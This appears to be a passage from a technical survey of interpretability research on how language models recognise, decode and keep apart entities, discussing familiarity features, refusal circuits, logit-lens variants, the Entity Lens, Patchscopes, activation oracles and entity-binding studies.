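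The paper's explanation of how the features work includes the same control. In the smaller Gemma, two attention heads in later layers move information about attributes from a name to later positions in the text. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they raise the scores of words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "basketball". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction to a known name reduced that attention, and adding the familiar-name direction to an unknown name increased it.

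Ferrando and colleagues then measured the average change in attention across all the later heads on 100 prompts, and compared it with the change produced by each of the ten random features. The familiar-name feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons for both sizes of Gemma, and in seven of ten for Llama. The unfamiliar-name feature lowered it significantly in nine comparisons for the smaller Gemma and all ten for Llama, but in only one for the larger Gemma. In that model, the second-best unfamiliar-name feature lowered attention significantly in nine. The mechanism therefore seems real in all three models, although the max-min rule doesn't always pick the feature with the most effect on attention.

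This probably explains why a steered model invents facts. If the familiar-name direction makes later heads attend to "Wilson Brown", they can pass on only associations with the name and the word "player", because the model has no stored career for that name.

The features had less effect on Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction made "yes" less likely for known entities, and adding the familiar-name direction made it slightly more likely for unknown ones. Asking a model whether it knows somebody is therefore a poor substitute for reading its hidden states.

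They also looked for a feature that predicts errors at the end of the question rather than the end of the name. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best such feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It also fires on news reports that say a cause is still under investigation or a patient's condition is undisclosed. It therefore seems to represent missing information in general, and may fire even when the question contains a familiar name.

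### From familiar or not to how much

Recognition comes in degrees, since a model may store one fact about a minor politician and hundreds about Napoleon. Gottesman and Geva's probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), reflects this by giving each entity a score between 0 and 1 that predicts the model's accuracy on questions about it. They put each name at the end of the sentence "This document describes ...", because hidden states at the start of a text are often unusual.

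KEEN has to predict how accurately a model answers questions about an entity. This accuracy was measured on generated questions, an average of 5.3 for each of 3,472 entities from PopQA. A question counted as correctly answered if the model's response to at least one phrasing of it contained any correct alias of the answer. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for his name was 0.67.

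KEEN's scores correlate with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, so they account for between a third and just under half of the variation in accuracy between entities. The scores tend to be too high for entities on which the model's accuracy is low and too low for those on which it is highest. Probes of the same kind that read only the last layer's attention or MLP output reached correlations of 0.49 to 0.63, so the choice of hidden state helps, but the information is available in several places.

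Gottesman and Geva also used KEEN to predict what share of the claims in model-written biographies Wikipedia supports. Its predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.66 and 0.77 for the two models they tried. Predictions from probes trained only on the question-answering scores still correlated with the biographies' accuracy at about 0.6, so KEEN's predictions don't just reflect how PopQA words its questions.

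KEEN's lead over Wikipedia popularity is smaller than it first appeared. Page views are very uneven, so a few celebrities with enormous totals can weaken an ordinary correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views, popularity correlated at 0.65 with the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and KEEN correlated at 0.66. KEEN stayed ahead for the other models and tasks, but an investigator who wants to show that a hidden state contains more than fame should still use the logarithm.

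One version of KEEN uses the scores that the logit lens gives to vocabulary words, and does about as well as the original. Its weights suggest another possible shortcut. The probe may partly be detecting that an entity belongs to a subject the model has learned well, such as politics or sport, rather than that the model has learned about this particular entity. For Pythia, a high score for "Senator" raises the prediction, and that word scores highly for the senator Rand Paul but also for Chelsea Clinton, who has never been a senator. "Players" scores highly for Charlton Athletic and for the baseball film *Moneyball*.

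Further training provides some evidence that the score responds to individual entities. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one entity at a time. Accuracy on questions about the entity rose by an average of 0.16, and its KEEN score by 0.18, although they hadn't retrained the probe. For other entities, accuracy fell while the scores barely moved, partly because the model still encoded facts that it no longer recalled. They also found that models decline to answer more questions about entities with low scores. Unlike Ferrando and colleagues, they didn't change the direction that the probe reads, so this finding doesn't show that models use that direction when they decline.

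### Does an unfamiliar name trigger a refusal?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They found evidence that it declines to answer by default and answers only when something overrides that default, rather than declining because a name is unfamiliar. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replace the MLPs, and traced which features raise or lower which others on a particular prompt. They then tested the hypotheses this suggested by changing features in the original model.

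When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. Features active in almost any conversation with a user switch this group on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a more general group for known entities and known answers, which suppresses the "can't answer" features. Artificially activating the known-entity group on the Batkin prompt made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

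A familiar name can also override a model's default of declining to answer, even when the model doesn't know the fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude chose a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it declined. Several of the known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. Claude had apparently answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it didn't know which papers were his.

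These are hand-picked examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that many of the interventions had to be very strong. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to cause a refusal, whereas steering Gemma along the corresponding direction could stop it from answering about a famous player. In Gemma, the familiar-name direction had little effect on refusals. Familiarity influences refusals in both studies, but the studies differ on which of the two signals has more control, and their different methods make the strengths hard to compare.

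Some models appear to answer by default instead. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 questions to Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen3 got 156 of the 296 questions about events before its training cutoff wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about later events, nearly all of which mention a year. Kazei also searched an autoencoder's 32,768 features for one that marks a confident wrong answer. He found only features for topics and phrasing, although one feature did mark the opening words of a refusal. He concludes that Qwen3's wrong answers come from its ordinary process of answering when a fact is missing.

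These questions aren't ideal for testing the account from Claude. A typical one asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968, so any unfamiliar name is in the answer rather than the question. PopQA is a closer comparison because each of its questions names an entity. In Kazei's sample of PopQA, Qwen3 declined 1.7% of the questions and Llama declined 62.9%. Kazei groups Llama with Gemma and Claude as models that decline by default, but he infers this about Llama from how often it refuses, not from features that suppress refusals.

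Chat training is the most likely reason for the difference. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma, although Google's report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, mentions training data that encourages refusals. Kazei tested only models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and he hadn't systematically checked the reference answers. Errors in the reference answers would change which answers count as wrong, but wouldn't affect which count as refusals.

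Kazei's steering experiments also give a reason to be careful when counting refusals. He took 30 questions that Qwen3 had answered wrongly and pushed its hidden state towards refusal just before it began to write. With a strong enough push, nearly every reply opened with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing any hidden state, had about the same result. In Gemma, very strong pushes turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, but pushes with a norm no larger than the hidden state's turned only 30 to 40%, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. Ferrando and colleagues steered with a different direction, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but their near-total refusal rates may partly reflect the strength of the push and the use of stock phrases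 to identify refusals.

### What familiarity leaves open

*NameRank*, a test described in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), asks a panel of models for information about people and counts an answer as recognition only if it states something true of the right person. An investigator can't compare what models recognise by counting refusals, because some models in the panel decline often, while others always produce a confident biography and would be counted as recognising everybody.

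Recognition measures based on hidden states also don't show which person the model has recalled. A feature that either fires or doesn't supplies at most one bit of information, but picking out one person in the made-up population of about a million takes 20 bits. The familiar-name feature could fire the same way on "Michael Jordan" whether the model had recalled the basketball player or someone else with that name. A KEEN score is more finely graded, but two people should get the same score if the model can answer the same share of questions about each.

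The labels can be wrong, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can guess attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or know an entity and miss the few attributes in the test. How often this happens depends on the type of entity. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of knowing each attribute, independently of the others. Players have three attributes in the dataset and films have six. With one question per attribute, the model would get every answer wrong for $0.75^3$, or 42%, of players, but for only $0.75^6$, or 18%, of films. About 16% of the players and 47% of the films would count as known, although the model knows the same proportion of facts about both. A model might also know a player's position, nickname and later career as a broadcaster, none of which is on the list. If the familiar-name feature fires on a player labelled unknown, the model may in fact know that player.

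## Decoding which entity a name or description brings up

Finding out which entity a model has recognised requires a decoder, a procedure that turns a hidden state into text. Decoders range from little more than a matrix multiplication to complete language models that answer questions about the hidden state. Powerful decoders can name entities that simple ones miss, but they make it harder to tell whether the name came from the hidden state or from the decoder.

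### Reading a hidden state one token at a time

The logit lens rescales a hidden state from an intermediate layer and reads it with the model's own unembedding matrix:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

The lens adds little knowledge, because $W_U$ contains one vector per token and doesn't store facts such as who sang which song. It can still make recall look more specific than it is. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a hidden state that encodes only "American soul singer" could give "Stevie" a high score before the model has retrieved any particular singer.

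The lens can also miss information, because it assumes that every layer uses the same format as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a correction known as the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ changes the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

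$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ stands in for all the layers that the logit lens skips. The top-scoring tokens are those that the hidden state tends to make the model write, immediately or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's output was mostly uninterpretable.

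Because $J_\ell$ summarises what later layers usually do, it could add associations that the hidden state doesn't yet contain. If later layers often turn a country into its capital, the lens might list the capital for a hidden state that encodes only the country. But the lens applies the same matrix to every input, so it can store far fewer facts than the layers it replaces. In its basic form it also scores only single tokens, which is a serious limitation for names because they usually have several.

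### The entity recall score

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to measure whether a description brings up a particular entity. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they take the hidden state $x^l$ at the last token of the description, which is the end of the song title. The entity recall score is the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of the entity's name:

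$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{l}(e, \tau) = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{l})\,W_U\big)_{\mathrm{index}(e^{(0)})}$$

Here $e$ is the entity, $\tau$ is the prompt, $e^{(0)}$ is the first token of the name, and LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling. A probability of 1% gives a score of −4.6, and 0.1% gives −6.9. These values mean little by themselves, because some names are more common than others in any text. The test is whether the score rises when the prompt changes from one that doesn't describe the entity to one that does.

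Yang and colleagues made this change in two ways. They replaced either the starting entity, changing "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'", or the relation, changing "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'". They applied both to 45,595 prompts of 52 types, built from well-known entities in Wikidata. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the score rose (50% is chance), at the layer where that percentage was highest.

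| Llama 2 model | Starting entity replaced | Relation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 63% |
| 13 billion parameters | 72% | 64% |
| 70 billion parameters | 78% | 76% |

When the starting entity changed, the share for the smallest model grew with depth and peaked in the last layer. The logit lens at that layer gives the model's output, so the score measures how likely the model is to write "Stevie" straight after the description. This is weaker evidence of an intermediate step than a peak in a middle layer would be. When the relation changed, the peak was in layer 20 of 32, so the score there can't be the model's output.

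The share also varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of prompt. With the starting entity replaced, it exceeded 80% for 18 of the 52 types in the smallest model and for 34 in the largest. Prompts that describe a country by its national anthem and ask for its president had some of the highest shares, at 97%, 92% and 100% in the three models. One of these prompts gives the anthem as 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh', which contains the country's name. The dataset lists that country as "Republic of Artsakh", and the score depends only on the first token, presumably "Republic".

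Any two names that begin with the same token get the same score from the same hidden state. If a model mistook 'Superstition' for a Stevie Nicks song, its score for Stevie Wonder would be just as high as if it had recalled the right singer. The comparison between prompts doesn't always remove this problem. The dataset describes the University of Mumbai as the university founded by John Wilson, and the University of Birmingham as the one founded by Joseph Chamberlain. Replacing one founder with the other changes the university, but the score is based on the token "University" both times. About 11% of the prompts describe a university, although some of the names, such as Duke University, begin with a more distinctive token.

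A model could also pass both versions of the test without working out who sang the song. Suppose that the score of "Stevie" before the softmax, $s$, is the sum of one part that depends on the title and another that depends on the relation. 'Superstition' raises it because the title often appears near the name, and "singer" raises it because it favours the names of singers. Changing either part of the description then raises the score, even though the model never combines them. This is a realistic possibility, since Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that contribute to answers separately in much this way. A stricter test would use all four combinations of title and relation:

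$$\big[s(\text{singer, Superstition}) - s(\text{singer, Thriller})\big] - \big[s(\text{plagiarist, Superstition}) - s(\text{plagiarist, Thriller})\big]$$

This difference is zero if the effects of the two parts are additive. A clearly positive value would show that "singer" and 'Superstition' together favour "Stevie" more than the sum of their separate effects.

Yang and colleagues ran a control experiment on the smallest model to check that the score relates to recall. If a comma follows "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", a natural continuation is "Stevie Wonder". They moved the hidden state at the end of the description in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest, and checked whether "Stevie" became more likely after the comma. In most middle and late layers, this happened more often than chance would predict. They describe this as indirect evidence. The score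 evidently relates to something that can affect later words, but pushing a hidden state towards a token might make that token more likely regardless of which person it refers to.

Scores from different models are also hard to compare, because a higher score in one model than in another is not a sign of better recall. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the entity recall score to study quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Quantized versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored lower than the original in early layers but much higher in later ones, even though quantization generally made the models tested worse at recalling facts.

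### Decoding the whole name

Scoring a first token avoids the harder task of recovering a name that spans several tokens. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained models to write out the whole name from one hidden state. They take the state $z^\ell$ at the last token of a name after layer $\ell$ and feed it back into the same model where a word's vector would normally go. They add one trained vector, $\theta_\ell$, which acts as an instruction to write the name. Training leaves the model frozen and chooses the vector that makes the correct names most likely:

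$$\theta_\ell = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(z^\ell,\, m)} \log P(m \mid z^\ell, \theta)$$

The sum runs over the training examples, and $m$ is the name each state came from. The method is called the Entity Lens when it is applied to arbitrary tokens in a text. For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, $\theta_\ell$ has 2,560 numbers, while the training set contains 7,820 different names. The vector can hardly store that many names, so the information has to come from either the hidden state or the model that decodes it.

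Morand and colleagues took the names from news articles. Most had two or three tokens, and an answer counted only if it matched the name exactly. The model received only the hidden state and the trained vector in one version of the test, and also the text where the name had appeared in the other. As a control, they trained new vectors to recover random three-token sequences from the same articles. The table shows the best results.

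| Input to the decoder | Names | Random three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state only | 65% | 9% |
| Hidden state and original text | 93% | 19% |

The model can copy the name from the text, so the 93% isn't evidence that the hidden state contains the whole name. But the model still has to find the right span and copy all of it, which it does far better for names than for random sequences. Morand and colleagues conclude that models treat names as units, which seems a fair reading of the second row.

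The first row is harder to interpret because names are more predictable than random sequences. A model that receives only "tower" could guess "Eiffel tower". Another result gives a rough estimate of how much guessing helps. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token contains no information about earlier tokens, yet Phi-2 recovered 33% of the names from it. Only about 13% of the names are a single token, so Phi-2 must have completed many of the others from their last token. The best hidden states, from the middle layers, gave 64%. The layers do add a lot of information about the name, but 33% is a better baseline than 9% for judging how much.

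Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency affected the results more than its length. Names that are common in the Pile, a large public training corpus, were easier to recover than rare ones, and the number of tokens mattered less once frequency was taken into account. The state at the last token is usually enough to recover the whole of a common name, almost as if the name were a single word in the vocabulary, but it often isn't enough for a rare one. For example, "Mandelbrot" ends in the token "t", and encoding the whole surname in the state at that token would be of little use to a model that can attend to the earlier tokens.

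Averaging the hidden states of all the name's tokens improved the results. Even averaging their starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, gave 51%, although this sometimes lost the order of the tokens, so that "ITALY" came out as "YALIT". But the same averaging made it harder to predict which country a landmark is in. A representation that makes the name easier to decode may therefore be a worse source of facts about the entity.

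Some of the decoder's mistakes are more informative than its successes. These are from Phi-2, without the original text:

| Name in the text | Decoded name | Likely relation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | Same city |
| Major | John Major | Same person |
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone | Two people in Italian football |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook | Two South Korean footballers |
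| IGLS | GLIS | Same letters in a different order |

All five count as failures under exact matching, but the first is good evidence of entity recall, since "Yangon" can't be inferred from the spelling of "Rangoon". The Mancini example suggests that the state encoded a nationality and a sport, or that the decoder recovered only those, and that the model then supplied a name that fit. The same process could produce a correct answer if the person is the most famous one who fits. Exact matching also can't distinguish two people called Michael Jordan, because the right answer is the same for both.

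Although Morand and colleagues trained the vectors on names, the Entity Lens can also decode descriptions. In a demonstration on the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", it produced "Paris" at "Lights" in late layers and "Eiffel Tower" at "landmark" in the last layer. It also produced "the United States of America" from the starting vector of "of" and "U.S. News & World Report" from the starting vector of "The". Training makes the lens produce a name for any input, so its outputs need to be compared with those it gives for states that shouldn't bring up any entity. The demonstration covers only a few phrases, and the 65% applies to names, not descriptions. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

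### Decoders that answer in words

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) needs no training. The investigator writes a prompt with a few examples of the desired output, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends it with a placeholder. The investigator then runs the model on this prompt, replacing the placeholder's hidden state with the one under study, and reads the continuation as a description of that state. A state from the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" might produce a sentence about Stevie Wonder.

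The model can recall new facts while it writes the description, so the description may include facts that the hidden state did not encode. Suppose an early hidden state identifies the song 'Superstition' but not its singer. After the investigator patches this state into the new prompt, the remaining layers can retrieve the singer and write Stevie Wonder's name. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the state encoded the singer. A simple check is to replace the placeholder with the song title. If the model still names Stevie Wonder, the patched state may have contained only the title.

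LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the decoder to answer questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives one or more hidden states together with a question in ordinary language, such as whether the text expressed a positive sentiment. After its second layer, it adds each hidden state $v$ to its own state $h$ at a placeholder:

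$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This scales $v$ to the length of $h$, so that the oracle can handle states of very different sizes. It then answers in words.

The oracle was trained on roughly one million examples from three kinds of task. It answered questions about instructions the model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted the words just before or after the tokens whose hidden states it was given. The prediction task can use any text, so its training data is almost unlimited. But it also trains the oracle to reconstruct text from hidden states, which is a problem for entity probes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion, in which an oracle rebuilds the surrounding text and answers from that text alone. Given a state from "the singer of 'Superstition'", the oracle could reconstruct those words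 and then recall Stevie Wonder from its own knowledge, even if the original model had not recalled him.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by further training three open models on synthetic biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a favourite food and a country of origin. They then gave each model a sentence that introduced a person by name, with no other information, and asked an oracle about the attributes. The oracle was built from the model as it was before the biographies, so it had not been trained on the answers. Oracles trained on the full data answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figure was 35%.

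The oracles therefore read some information that came from the models' training rather than from the text. They also missed most of what the models could express, since the trained models answered more than 80% of open questions about the same people. Some of this gap may come from the models, which may not encode the facts robustly at the name. They did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions to require a yes or no.

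No such separation exists for a real singer like Stevie Wonder, because the oracle learned about him from the same data as the model it examines. The oracle's confidence isn't much help either. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes several improvements, including using states from multiple layers and training on text written by the model itself, but expects them to solve the problems only partly.

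### The order in which entities appear

If a model answers a question in steps, decoders should find the entities in the order of the steps. A longer version of the running example asks for the capital of the country where the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' was born. The steps lead from the song to Stevie Wonder, his mother Lula, the United States and finally Washington. On the simplest account, each entity appears in a deeper layer than the one before, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

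In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this account on questions with two, three or four steps. They used GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and kept only questions where the model got the final answer and every separate step right. They used Patchscopes to look for each entity at the end of the starting name ('Superstition' in the example) and at the end of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared in the decoder's output. The table shows the averages for Llama 3, which has 32 layers. The last column covers only questions where both entities could be decoded.

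| Steps in the question | First intermediate entity, at the end of the starting name | Final answer, at the end of the question | Questions where the final answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 | 37% |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 | 46% |
| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 | 70% |

On average, the order reverses only for the four-step questions in Llama 3. In GPT-J, the final answer always appeared later than the first intermediate entity. Liu and colleagues therefore write that two-step questions show no reversal, but they found one in 37% of individual two-step cases in Llama 3. A researcher who looks only at averages for two-step questions, as in many earlier studies, could easily conclude that the steps always happen in order.

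The reversal matters because a hidden state in layer 4 can use other tokens' states only from earlier layers. If "Washington" is already present at the end of the question in layer 4, the model can't have derived it from a representation of Stevie Wonder that first appears at the song title in layer 5. It could still have derived it from one that Patchscopes failed to decode, or from one at another token.

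The layer numbers also depend on a noisy method. Liu and colleagues warn that Patchscopes produces somewhat random text for early layers, and that common names, such as those of countries and cities, can appear by accident. A single accidental "Washington" in an early layer makes the answer look early, but "Lula" is much less likely to appear by chance. When the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the questions, the order for four-step questions in Llama 3 stayed reversed, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter. The decoder might also have worked out some of the answers itself, since an early state at the end of the question may contain enough of the question's wording for a guess.

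Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by proposing that a model recalls entities along several routes at once. One route goes through the steps in order. Another goes directly from the wording of the question to likely answers, so that a question about a capital makes well-known capitals available early on. They write the probability of the answer $e_n$ to a question $x$ as a sum over routes $\pi$:

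$$P(e_n \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\,P(e_n \mid \pi, x)$$

The direct route resembles the shortcuts that Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude from their questions. On this account, the step-by-step route seen in earlier studies is the most common one, but not the only one.

To test whether the early signals affect the answer, Liu and colleagues patched single states from a run with a noisy starting name into an undamaged run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early states near the end of the question had more effect than those at the starting name. In Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, they had much less. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models depend more on the direct route, but it also means that Llama 3 may encode an early "Washington" that has little effect on its answer.

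Decoding still helps explain failures. When Llama 3 and GPT-J knew every separate step but got the full question wrong, Liu and colleagues found the entities from later steps less often than when the models answered correctly. The models had the facts, but the longer question didn't bring up those entities strongly enough for Patchscopes to find them.

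## Testing whether a model keeps one entity apart from another

Decoding a name correctly with the Entity Lens doesn't show whether a model treats two mentions of that name as one person or two, and neither does recovering facts. A model might track an entity without encoding any identifying fact about it, just as someone who overhears two strangers on a train can keep track of who said what without knowing anything that would identify either of them later. Tracking therefore needs its own test.

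Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested how models handle ambiguity, where one name stands for several entities, and variability, where one entity has several names. In their data, "Oxford" stands for the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each. As an example of variability, writers also call the Māori All Blacks, a New Zealand rugby team, "NZ Maori". A model that handles both problems should have clearly different hidden states for the city and the university, and similar ones for the two names of the team.

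They measured a name's ambiguity by its entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of its uses that refer to entity $i$. The entropy is about 1.7 bits for "Oxford" and only 0.3 bits for "Ohio", which nearly always means the state and occasionally the river. They measured the variability of an entity's names by counting how many letters have to change to turn one name into another, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging over all pairs of names.

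### Reading the sentence twice

In "Oxford has thousands of students", the hidden state at "Oxford" can't depend on the words that show it means the university, because they come later. Sakata and colleagues therefore gave the model every sentence twice in a row and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the name in the second copy, where attention can draw on the whole first copy. This makes the test fairer, but the results reflect what a model can compute on a second reading, which may be more than it encodes at the name in ordinary text.

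They then measured how well the hidden states of about 164,500 sentences group by entity:

1. Average the hidden states of all mentions of an entity $e$. The result is the entity's centroid.
2. Assign every mention in the dataset to the nearest centroid. The mentions assigned to $e$ form $\mathrm{Cluster}(e)$.
3. Compare this cluster with $\mathrm{Class}(e)$, the mentions that really stand for $e$.

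The comparison uses two quantities:

$$\mathrm{Purity}(e) = \frac{|\mathrm{Cluster}(e) \cap \mathrm{Class}(\hat{e})|}{|\mathrm{Cluster}(e)|}, \qquad \mathrm{IP}(e) = \frac{|\mathrm{Cluster}(e) \cap \mathrm{Class}(e)|}{|\mathrm{Class}(e)|}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the most common entity in the cluster, usually $e$ itself. Purity resembles precision, since it falls when the cluster includes mentions of other entities. Inverse purity (IP) resembles recall, since it falls when the entity's own mentions are placed in other clusters. Suppose a dataset has ten mentions of Barack Obama, and eight of them are in his cluster along with four mentions of Michelle Obama. Purity is then 8/12, or 0.67, and inverse purity is 8/10, or 0.8. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.73.

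Random vectors can pass this test if they have enough dimensions. Suppose that every entity has $n$ mentions, and that each mention gets a vector of $d$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each vector is included in its own entity's centroid, so its expected squared distance from that centroid is $d(1 - 1/n)$, compared with $d(1 + 1/n)$ for any other entity's centroid. The gap of $2d/n$ grows in proportion to $d$, but chance variation grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, so with enough dimensions almost every random vector is nearest to its own entity's centroid.

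Sakata and colleagues therefore compared scores at different numbers of dimensions. They shortened the hidden states with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate mentions with different entity labels. They also tested FastText, an older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dimensions | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | GPT-2 | FastText | Random vectors |
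|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 4,096 | 0.93 | – | – | 0.99 |

The rest of the study uses 20 dimensions, because the models' scores barely rise beyond that and random vectors still fail. Llama 2 scores 0.91, only slightly above the 0.85 that FastText gets without reading the sentence. Only 602 of the 24,289 different names in the data are ambiguous, so the name alone is usually enough.

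LDA may also have raised the models' scores, because it uses the entity labels. The random vectors don't show by how much, since Sakata and colleagues generated them in 20 dimensions instead of reducing longer ones. Fitting LDA on some mentions and scoring it on others would give a cleaner estimate.

### Shared names and alternative names

The separate tests of ambiguity and variability are more informative. For each, Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against the difficulty of the names and took the area under the curve, which is roughly an average F1 over easy and hard cases.

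| Representation | Ambiguity, best layer | Variability, best layer | Variability, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 | – |
| One random vector per name | 0.38 | 0.41 | – |
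| New random vector for every mention | 0.67 | 0.00 | – |

In Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, the ambiguity score starts at 0.38 before the first layer, where "Georgia" has the same vector in every sentence. It reaches 0.87 by layer 8, where mentions of the country and the American state form separate groups, and stays at about that level to the end. The variability score peaks at layer 7 and then falls steadily. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this may be because later layers are preparing the next word. Fairly early layers are therefore better for testing whether a model treats two names as one entity. Even there, the models do badly when an entity's names have little in common. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, the F1 score was 0.5.

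The comparison with FastText overstates the models' lead on ambiguity. Giving every mention a new random vector scores 0.67, because the test compares the uses of one name at a time and so leaves only a few centroids to choose from. The baselines also ignore the surrounding words. Sentences about the country of Georgia and sentences about the state tend to have different topics, so hidden states that encoded only the topic might also form two groups. A baseline built from the sentence without the name would show how much of the score this explains.

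Sakata and colleagues also looked for effects on the output by having Llama 2 complete sentences such as "[name] was founded in" for 20 organisations with similar names and 20 with very different ones. The most common answer for an organisation accounted for 71% of its completions in the similar-name group and 39% in the other. For example, Llama 2 answered 1934 for "Red Crescent Society" and 1919 for "Red Crescent". The unusual names may also be rarer, which would make the answers less reliable regardless of how the model groups the names.

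In a more direct test, they patched the hidden state of a mention into a question asking whether X refers to, say, San Diego or San Francisco. With states from early layers, Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. The patched states clearly affect the answer, but a state that encoded only the name "San Diego" would be enough to answer correctly. Accuracy also correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well an entity's mentions had clustered.

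### Entities that exist only in the prompt

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested models on people who first appear in the prompt, so a model can't have stored anything about them. They gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", a model must encode that Thailand goes with Bob, not just that the text mentions two people and two countries.

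They propose that the model marks each pair with a binding identifier, a vector that it adds to the hidden states of both the person and the country. For the $k$-th pair, with entity $e$ and attribute $a$, the states are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

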